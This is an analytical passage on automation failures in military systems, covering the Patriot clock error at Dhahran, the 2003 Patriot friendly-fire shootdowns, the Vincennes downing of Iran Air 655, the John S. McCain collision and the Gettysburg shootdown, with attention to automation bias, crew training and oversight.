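The Army had designed Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It expected batteries to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place. From 1988 it upgraded them to also engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel stayed in fixed positions and faced Iraqi Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. Those engagements were too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. They had good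 reason to abandon the original operating guidance, but the automatic mode was no better than before at telling friends from enemies.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base there, never engaged it. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

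When Patriot's radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and examined only that part of the sky, called the *range gate*. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection.

The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the software converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer, a 1970s design, could keep only 24 binary digits, so the converted time fell behind by about a ten-millionth of a second at each tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second, and a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

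| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by half the gate's width, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous running. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted five times that far.

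The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software. The data showed that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify a length of time. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. The corrected software had to travel by air and road through a war zone, and arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

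Crews could have prevented the problem without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The office could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figures by simple proportion, since a 20 per cent shift in 8 hours means a 50 per cent shift in 20. Because nobody did this calculation, the crews were not told to restart within 20 hours.

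*Machine Failing* blames the failure on the gap between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that a better Army culture or structure could not have prevented it. The second claim is doubtful, because the project office had the data, knew the direction of the error and had a way to reach every battery. An organisation that treated small anomalies as warnings, as high-reliability theory recommends, would probably have asked how long its batteries were actually running.

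### Confidence after the Gulf War

The Army remained largely confident in Patriot after the failure. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of a 2004 news story, the Army and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent against Scuds, but the General Accounting Office later put the number of interceptions at no more than four out of 47. Physicists were still debating the evidence in 1999, when Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues reviewed it in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*.

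Signs of the problem that mattered in 2003 also appeared earlier. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, part of its history of the Gulf War, mentions a "flurry of Patriot false targets" early in the fighting. Hawley heard anecdotes about crews in automatic mode nearly firing on friendly aircraft. In 1992, while drafting the paper that an investigator later called a prediction, he urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with that mode, but "got nowhere". The Army later cut training time and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers.

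Several operational tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training and standard procedures never covered it. As at Dhahran, part of the organisation knew about a fault that was unknown to the crews who had to work around it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

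### The Tornado

The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries for the 2003 war, and four allies deployed another 22. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

Early on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had a fault in its identification friend or foe equipment that its crew did not know about. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. The most likely explanation was a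 power failure, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning.

The Tornado began its descent towards the base. At about 2.45 a.m., a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's display showed the missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They launched one interceptor, which hit the Tornado at 2.48 a.m., at an altitude of 17,938 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. (British documents use the military's standard clock, three hours behind Kuwait, and so date the loss to 22 March.)

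Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The start time above comes from The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, which puts three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The British inquiry gives the crew one minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry is probably the better source, since it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. In a minute the crew could have asked someone else about the label, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or reject it.

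This crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without the wider air picture, they could not see that ZG710 was one of a pair of Tornados following the published route home, or that the other aircraft's transponder was working.

The inquiry also criticised the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had based the definition on the many types in use around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. A fast aircraft descending towards a base near the battery could fit this definition. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had stressed generic threats and early firing, and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

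The computer had classified the track as a missile partly because it received no reply to an identification query. When the crew queried the track again, the same broken transponder failed to reply, so the second query was a weaker check than it appeared. Patriot could also send a simpler, unencrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

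U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, said that the failure of the Tornado's transponder had caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it named the rules themselves as a cause, along with the faulty transponder, misleading instructions to aircrew and poor route planning.

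### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

At about 11.30 p.m. on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. One battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which labelled the track hostile. A second battery then also reported a missile. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024), which also recounts White's case, the second report strengthened the belief that the threat was real.

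The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries under the command post were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting kept them from firing. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system engaged the track. Two interceptors launched, and White radioed that he could see them. His father later told reporters that the interceptors destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

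Because the batteries were in automatic mode, an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. It would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, where a launch still needs an operator's consent. The Army had improvised the standby procedure during the war, and it worked only if everyone who could lift it remembered which mode the batteries were in.

Accounts differ on what the radars detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. According to Hawley (2017), electromagnetic interference had produced a track where there was no object, and the interceptor flew to the predicted position, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft nearby. If Hawley is right, better identification equipment would not have helped,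 because the track the crews were looking at was not an aircraft. The same interference may also have produced the second battery's report, in which case that report was not independent confirmation of a missile.

The accounts of the order differ as well. Central Command's summary says that the command post had to launch quickly, which suggests a deliberate decision, but also that soldiers violated the procedures for bringing a launcher to launch status. The Army board held that the director should have stopped the engagement after launch, but if White's father was right about the flight time, the director had less than ten seconds to notice an unexpected launch, realise that the target was false and abort. That supports Hawley's complaint of hindsight bias, though the board's full evidence is classified.

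### Two in eleven or three in twelve

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore gives a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted three friendly-fire incidents. It included one on 24 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, as AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Adding this incident to the 11 engagements gives three in 12, or 25 per cent.

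Two in 11 is the right figure for the share of Patriot firings that were aimed at friendly aircraft. The F-16 incident belongs in a broader count of how often Patriot crews and friendly pilots endangered each other, but three in 12 is not a meaningful rate for that, because the 12 excludes all the other times a radar tracked a friendly aircraft and nothing happened. Neither figure is a dependable estimate for future wars. With only two cases in 11, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 2 to 52 per cent.

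Measured against flights, the danger looks tiny. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

These two figures are compatible because friendly aircraft heavily outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose Patriot's computer correctly recognised all nine missiles and wrongly classified only one in 10,000 of the 41,000 friendly sorties as a threat. It would still produce about four false threats, so nearly a third of the roughly 13 threats shown to crews would be friendly aircraft.

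| Friendly sorties wrongly classified as threats | False threats in 41,000 sorties | False share of all threats, with 9 missiles | False share of all threats, with 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

The last column shows why a crew could reasonably trust the same computer in a heavy missile attack. With 900 incoming missiles and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 220 reported threats would be false. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automating the defence in Iraq would have made more sense against the mass attacks that never came. Without those attacks, the label "hostile" was much less reliable, even if the software was unchanged.

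The problem may have been worse for anti-radiation missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a Central Command list of Iraqi launches that includes ballistic missiles, artillery rockets and one cruise missile. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, then every time a Patriot computer classified a track as one, it was wrong, however rarely this happened. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known this, but planners who knew what Iraq owned could have told them that such a missile was unlikely, or narrowed the computer's classification criteria.

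The example is simplified in two ways. Several radars could observe each sortie many times, and the Defense Science Board estimated there may have been millions of such observations. The error rate per observation must therefore have been much lower than the rate per sortie. False tracks from interference depend on how many radars operate near each other, and would appear even if no friendly aircraft were flying.

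Such tracks may have been common. CBS-11, a Dallas television station whose reporter Robert Riggs accompanied a Patriot unit, reported in 2004 that hundreds of false missile tracks had appeared during the war. Riggs described operators wondering whether a target was "a figment of a computer's imagination", in an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces. If there were hundreds, then crews, procedures or the software stopped nearly all of them from leading to a launch. Some crews would also have seen plenty of evidence against trusting the system without question, and the Army's guidance would not have matched what they saw.

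### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. All nine missiles that threatened defended areas drew an interceptor, and the board was confident that at least eight of the nine engagements had succeeded. It attributed the friendly fire to three weaknesses:

- The encrypted identification system, Mode 4, "performed very poorly". It had done so in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it.
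- Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks and not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

Major General Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the investigators' files, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could, without working out which tasks this left to the operators or whether people could do them. Commanders and trainers had then encouraged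 crews to rely on the automation, which made automation bias likely.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" that took the place of judgment, and concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to people with so little preparation (quoted in Hawley and Mares, 2007, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*). The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". These descriptions can both be true, because the crew had completed a course that consisted largely of routines. A soldier who performs a routine perfectly may still not know what to do when the computer is wrong.

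Rotation made the problem worse. The Army often put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion posts. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley called Patriot units "very turbulent places" for personnel. Two wars were partly responsible, but so was the Army's normal personnel system, which moved soldiers on before they had mastered the job. He estimated that soldiers needed several years to reach even a solid working standard.

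Turnover cannot be the whole explanation, because the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley researchers studied had good records despite high turnover. One likely difference is practice, since a flight-deck crew launches and recovers real aircraft every day at sea, and newcomers learn beside people who have done it hundreds of times. A Patriot crew may never fire at a real target, so its experience has to come from exercises, and the Army's exercises seldom included the unusual cases that mattered.

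Hawley's team was well placed to explain the Army's habits, but its evidence does not show that better training would have saved either aircraft. Dozens of batteries had similarly trained crews, and only a few were involved in a shootdown. Missing communications and the aircraft's dead transponder set the Tornado shootdown apart, and a false track and a misunderstood order set the F/A-18 shootdown apart. Poor training probably made crews less able to cope with such circumstances. The team could have tested this by running more and less trained crews through reconstructions of both engagements. Hawley had also been warning about automatic mode for more than a decade, so he was not neutral, although the two boards reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

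### What the Army changed

The first change came during the war. After White's death, the U.S. Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval for each launch, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but there is often no time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile, and Hawley thought the restriction effectively took Patriot out of combat. Iraq launched no more missiles that would have tested it. The restriction was still largely in place in 2017.

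The Army later replaced the standby procedure with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. This addresses the cause of the F/A-18 accident, since making a launcher ready no longer fires it. It would have been less likely to save the Tornado if, as the British inquiry says, the crew decided to launch, because they would presumably have consented.

The Army also accepted that the computer could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley and Mares warned that rehearsing those incidents would not be enough, because crews would face different surprises in the next war. Crews also had to avoid replacing blind faith in the computer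 with general mistrust, which the experiments on algorithm aversion suggest is a danger.

The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a test query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. Both were simple ways to detect a failed transponder. The first would probably have revealed ZG710's fault if it was present at take-off.

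### Later tests of the crews

A 2006 test of new Patriot software was the first good opportunity to see whether crews had improved. The software, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. The Army also tried a larger command post for firing decisions, because it no longer thought two people in a van could handle them. During the months of preparation, Hawley's team saw the unit complete its training events without reaching the required standard. In the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent".

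The evidence is worrying, but it comes from one unit learning unfamiliar software, and Hawley himself argued that poor preparation undermines a test's results. An experienced crew with familiar equipment might have performed differently. Still, the errors show that the Army had not yet learned to prepare crews for a system it was changing. By Hawley's account, the request to release the software to units was nevertheless made with little regard for the crew problems.

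Hawley's team then worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a different kind of training, in which soldiers from an operational unit repeatedly practised difficult cases with expert instructors and detailed feedback. Hawley reported good results but gave no figures, and the team was evaluating its own idea. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered more. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) had already named short training, rapid job changes and weak motivation among trainees as obstacles to expertise, none of which buying equipment solves.

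Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who was not part of Hawley's team, wrote after a later test that Patriot's growing complexity required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". The Army Research Institute then reviewed nine years of research on Patriot in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014). The review found three recurring concerns: operators lacked expertise with automated systems, their skills decayed, and crews communicated and coordinated poorly. It relied heavily on Hawley's work, so it is only partly independent confirmation. It recommended that the Army study what experts and whole teams do, as well as listing each soldier's tasks, and the Air Defense School agreed to try this on Patriot training.

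By 2017 Hawley saw some progress but thought the main problems remained. Training was not much longer, and most changes were additions to old courses. Soldiers still moved on from the console before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script. He had come to doubt that anyone knew what adequate training for the job would be, and said that reliably supervising a complex automated system was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

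The Cove used the Tornado's loss to prepare Australian crews for NASAMS, a new air-defence system, and argued that the Army should let them stay in the same job for longer, even if this partly disrupted their usual career path. Patriot was suspected again after a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026, although New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* noted that some anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

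## Investigations of three US warship accidents

Patriot's accidents involved one weapon and one army, so some of their causes may be specific to them. The U.S. Navy has had comparable accidents with other automated equipment. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, in 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker, and in 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a fighter from the carrier it was protecting. The *McCain* accident involved steering rather than weapons, but the ship's crew were also supervising a computerised system. Both the Navy and an independent safety agency investigated that accident, so their findings can be compared.

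### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles and can track many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military shared with civilian airlines. Its route to Dubai took it towards the *Vincennes*. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the ship destroyed it, killing all 290 people on board.

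Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A Navy laboratory used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct, second by second, what Aegis had recorded. The tapes show that the airliner stayed inside its assigned air corridor and climbed steadily to 13,500 feet. It sent only one identification code, in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

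The Aegis computer held evidence that pointed to an airliner, but Fogarty's findings do not support the common claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as one and the crew overruled it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. Operators supplied the track's labels. One first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as local guidance required for every track that originated in Iran, and another later tagged it as an F-14 on one of the large screens.

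The accident is therefore a poor example of automation bias. Fogarty thought the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Rogers relied instead on his crew, who were wrong about the aircraft's identity and altitude.

The possible F-14 identification came from a stray signal. The equipment for querying transponders checked for replies from a set distance, which did not change as an aircraft moved. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the equipment continued to check for replies near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared only briefly, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner's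 track, but the operator announced a possible F-14 to everyone on the voice circuit.

### Why the crew reported a descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer helping to manage the air picture then began to report that it was descending, and repeated this whenever the circuit was free. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report, Rogers decided to fire.

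Because the tapes contradicted the crew's testimony, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They proposed *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who expect a certain course of events unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would probably descend.

*Machine Failing* agrees with later researchers who blame too much information and awkward displays. The large screens could not show altitude, which the crew had to read from a small panel of figures on each console. The panel did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis in the Vietnam War, had asked for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s.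 He recalled screaming at his boss about it, without success.

Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might simply have confused the aircraft's altitude with its range, which appeared on the same panel. Two details support this. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, wrote that the petty officer had reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who read miles of range as thousands of feet would report that rate for any approaching aircraft. The petty officer also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tapes show it at almost 13,000.

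Another possible explanation is the change of track number. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. *Machine Failing* summarises a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, who suggested that the crew asked for information on the old number and received the wrong aircraft's data.

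Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no second aircraft shared the number 4131. That finding does not rule out Dotterway's theory, because the network had reused another number, 4474. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes show about 385. The similarity between 448 and 445 could be a coincidence. The theory also explains the reports from the last half minute less well, because 4474 had dropped out of the system by then. A confusion of range with altitude fits those reports better.

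Scenario fulfilment is compatible with each of these explanations. A bad panel makes a misreading more likely, and the expectation of an attack makes people less likely to question it. If expectation were the only cause, however, designers would have little to fix. The evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributed, partly because the laboratory could not recover the console actions of Rogers and his two senior advisers, so nobody knows what information they called up in the final minutes.

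### Checks that relied on the same report

Before firing, the *Vincennes* sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on a civilian one. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. At least two of the military ones were addressed to an Iranian fighter, so an airline pilot who heard them would have had no reason to answer. The crew nevertheless took the silence as evidence of hostility.

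Rogers also asked his superior for permission to fire. The superior's headquarters agreed, on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. The headquarters had no usable live data link and could consider only what the *Vincennes* had told it, so its consent added no independent check.

The best check aboard the ship was a senior officer whom Rogers had placed beside him to oversee air defence. According to Crist, a quick look at the panel in front of this officer would have shown a rising altitude. The officer passed on the report of a descent without looking, and later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio, which left less time for checking.

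To put his best officer beside him, Rogers had given the task of coordinating the ship's own air defence to an inexperienced officer who had learned it only on the job. In the last minutes this coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons, and a colleague who needed the coordinator's authorisation pressed a request button more than 20 times. Fogarty found that the petty officer had stepped into a leading role because he saw the coordinator as weak.

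Some people on both ships suspected that the aircraft was civilian. An officer on the *Vincennes* stood up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the *Sides*, two sailors judged it to be a civilian flight and remembered telling the officer in charge of weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. He then turned his attention to another aircraft. Fogarty's timeline records no message from the *Sides* to correct the *Vincennes*.

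Rogers had little time to resolve any of this. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired and spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, books and loose equipment flew around the control room.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and wrote that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer was at fault for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. Crist had reported one administrative censure, but a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that the Secretary of Defense ordered him to withdraw it.

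The tapes made a large difference to the inquiry because without them, investigators would have had matching accounts from several witnesses of a descent that never happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, which was close to what the crew believed.

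### The steering of the *John S. McCain*

Early on 21 August 2017, the *McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the crowded Singapore Strait. The crew wanted to move control of the engines from the helm to a neighbouring console, the lee helm, and keep steering control at the helm. They moved the port throttle, but left the starboard throttle at the helm and transferred steering control by mistake. Professional Mariner, citing the official accident report, times the mistake at 05:20:39.

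As steering control moved, the rudders, which had been angled 3 degrees to starboard, returned to straight ahead. That angle had kept the ship on course against wind and current, so the ship began to turn slowly to port. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. According to The Diplomat (2017), control was at the digital console an arm's length away, and nobody thought to take it back at the wheel. Over the next two minutes, the crew moved control five times between the wheel, the console and an emergency station at the stern.

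Meanwhile, the crew tried to slow the ship, but the sailor at the lee helm reduced only the port throttle. This left the port engine at 44 revolutions a minute and the starboard engine at 87, which pushed the ship further to port. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the Navy, found that nobody was checking the sailor's actions against the orders. A mistaken rudder movement from the emergency station then delayed the attempt to turn away.

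The ships collided at 5.24. The tanker's bow crushed a sleeping compartment from 15 feet wide to 5 feet, and the compartment flooded in less than a minute, according to the Naval Safety Command. Ten of the twelve sailors inside died.

According to Soule's analysis of the accident, which draws on ideas about high reliability, tests ruled out a fault in the electrical, mechanical or hydraulic parts of the steering. The crew had lost track of which console was in control, and the displays made it hard to tell. *Machine Failing* describes the screens as too densely packed for operators to interpret the alerts easily, and the touch-screen throttles as giving less physical feedback than levers would have.

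The steering was in a backup mode, which let one station take control without another's agreement. Soule describes this as the ship's usual setting. *Machine Failing* adds that the commander had grown used to it partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. Sailors also told Navy investigators that they regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The crew's problem was closer to distrust of automation than to automation bias. They had sensible reasons to avoid functions they found confusing, but doing so removed a safeguard.

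Training should have helped the crew recover, but the watch qualification did not require sailors to show that they could transfer steering and engine control between consoles. The helmsman also misunderstood the emergency override button, and using it was the first step in the procedure for lost steering (Paradies, 2019). Several of the bridge crew were severely fatigued, and some did not know that a collision was coming until it happened. Yet the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’: Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reported that the crew could still have prevented it half a minute before impact. That was probably enough time for rested people who knew the system.

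### Four accounts of one collision

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists as contributing factors the crew's confusion, their failure to follow the emergency procedure and the use of backup mode.

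The board also found that the design of the touch-screen system had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", as quoted by gCaptain, but left this finding out of its statement of probable cause. Although it was an independent agency and had identified a design problem, it put more weight on the organisation that used the system. That is defensible because the system had run for years without a major incident, though crews may have been compensating for its faults during that time.

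The Navy at first blamed the crew. It dismissed the ship's top officers and by January 2018 had announced charges against the commander, including negligent homicide, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. In a wider review, the Navy was more critical of the equipment and noted that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators used to older controls.

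Singapore's transport ministry held its own inquiry, which blamed both missteps by the destroyer's crew and insufficient action by the tanker's crew. The American board disagreed about the tanker, concluding that the *Alnic MC*'s master could not reasonably have recognised the danger from the destroyer's sudden turn in time.

### The *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

The *Gettysburg* was a cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, with a later version of Aegis. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. As the jets returned to land on the carrier, the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both.

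The two airmen in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile following their jet. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

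Unlike the *Vincennes*, the *Gettysburg* had unreliable information. Its IFF equipment had intermittently been displaying old replies or failing to match replies to tracks from other ships. A friendly jet with a working transponder could therefore look like one that had not replied. Link 16, a data network through which aircraft and ships share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.

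The backups were also weaker than usual. The *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. These faults had different causes, so the loss of so many checks at once was partly bad luck. But the IFF and Link 16 problems had lasted long enough that the crew could have planned around them.

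Sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. Marine Corps Times quotes the investigators as blaming an "expectation and false belief" that both the IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew labelled the two jets "unknown", and observers aboard thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so anything still flying towards the ships looked like an attack.

### A ship that had trained apart

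The cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time under way. They operated together on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The *Gettysburg* rejoined the group in the Red Sea a few days before the strike and took no part in planning it. The air wing's plan for air defence did not reach every unit, and the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that evening that strike aircraft had switched to defending the ships.

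Earlier training had been limited. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that the ships had needed more than two days of sailing together to find what did not work and try something else. The Berkeley researchers had seen risks rise on a carrier when the Navy cut its training period by two weeks. The *Gettysburg*'s case differs because it concerns practice between ships, and drills aboard the cruiser alone would not have taught its crew how the strike group's carrier recovered its jets.

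Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reported that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns, and had relied too much on the ship's technology. The Navy calls voicing such concerns "forceful backup". This reliance on technology is closer to automation bias than anything on the *Vincennes*, although the crew seem to have trusted the equipment mainly because nobody had told them it was failing.

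Other people noticed the mistake as it happened. The strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what the crew had called a missile, and someone on the radio told the ship to stop shooting. The officer in charge of the group's watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. The *Gettysburg* had fired both its missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet.

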